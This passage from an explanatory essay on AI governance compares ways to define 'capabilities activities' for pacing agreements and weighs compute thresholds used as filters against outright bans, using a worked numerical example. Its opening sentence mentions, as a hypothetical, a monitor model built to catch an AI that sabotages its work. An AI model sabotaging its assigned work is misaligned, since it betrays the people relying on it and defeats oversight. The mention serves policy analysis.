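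Suppose a safety team trains a model to spot errors in computer code, to catch an AI that sabotages its work. Another team can use the same model to grade answers while training an AI to write better code. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the safety team's project probably counts as capabilities work, although the team had the opposite purpose. Dean and Larsen think the exact boundary matters little, as long as no company can make large gains in capability with compute it has labelled as something else.

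Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, deliberately accept the same over-inclusion. They want a classification that reasonable experts would largely agree on and that still slows progress when companies relabel their projects. The simplest way to meet these tests is to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety and on outside users, but they would rather misclassify harmless work than miss work that advances capabilities.

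This approach stays useful longer than a numerical limit because it covers new training methods as soon as someone invents them. But it is a standard, and someone has to apply it to thousands of projects inside a private company. Dean and Larsen would have AI and human reviewers sort the projects and an outside auditor check the result. That may work within one country, but between rivals, each government would have to let the auditor see its companies' most valuable research or accept the other side's labels.

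AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a blunter option that avoids most of the sorting. During a temporary pause, companies could be required to use all their compute to run existing models. An inspector would then need to determine only whether a chip was training a model or running one, which is easier than determining what the research was for.

### Compute as a first filter

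Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but say the thresholds have a more modest purpose. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that regulators should use them to identify models that may be risky, and then require notification, tests and a risk assessment. The safeguards a model needs would depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures as the technology changes.

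Compute suits this purpose because a developer largely settles how much to use before training begins, when the model's capabilities cannot yet be tested. An auditor can check the figure afterwards, and a given amount means the same thing in every company. Epoch AI also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute.

Using a threshold as a filter also reduces the loss when it catches harmless models. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a threshold catches 20 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. A law that bans everything above the threshold also bans 12 harmless models. If each was worth 50 units, the loss is 600 units. If the law only requires a test costing 1 unit per model, testing all 20 costs 20 units. Either way, the threshold misses 2 dangerous models.

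As a threshold ages, it mostly misses more dangerous models, and here the defence is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, so that the same threshold catches only 4 of the 10. A filter would then miss the other six, just as a ban would. The filter's advantage is that regulators can lower its threshold at much less expense. If a lower threshold caught 60 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, testing them all would cost 60 units, while banning them would eliminate 51 harmless models worth 2,550 units. A government might therefore well agree to the tests even if it would never agree to the ban.

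The EU's threshold is a filter of this kind, since developers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can add models below the line. Under a ban such as Scher and colleagues', however, the number itself determines the outcome, and each reduction forbids more useful work. They chose a strict limit anyway because they think one mistake could be fatal. If they are right, avoiding that mistake justifies banning the harmless models in the example.

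A threshold used as a filter also depends on further requirements for the models it selects. In the many jurisdictions that do not require developers to test their models, it would produce little more than a list of large models. Such a list might still be useful in an agreement between states. A government has much less reason to hide a training run it only has to declare than one it would have to stop, so inspectors would probably learn more from a duty to notify than from a ban at the same threshold.
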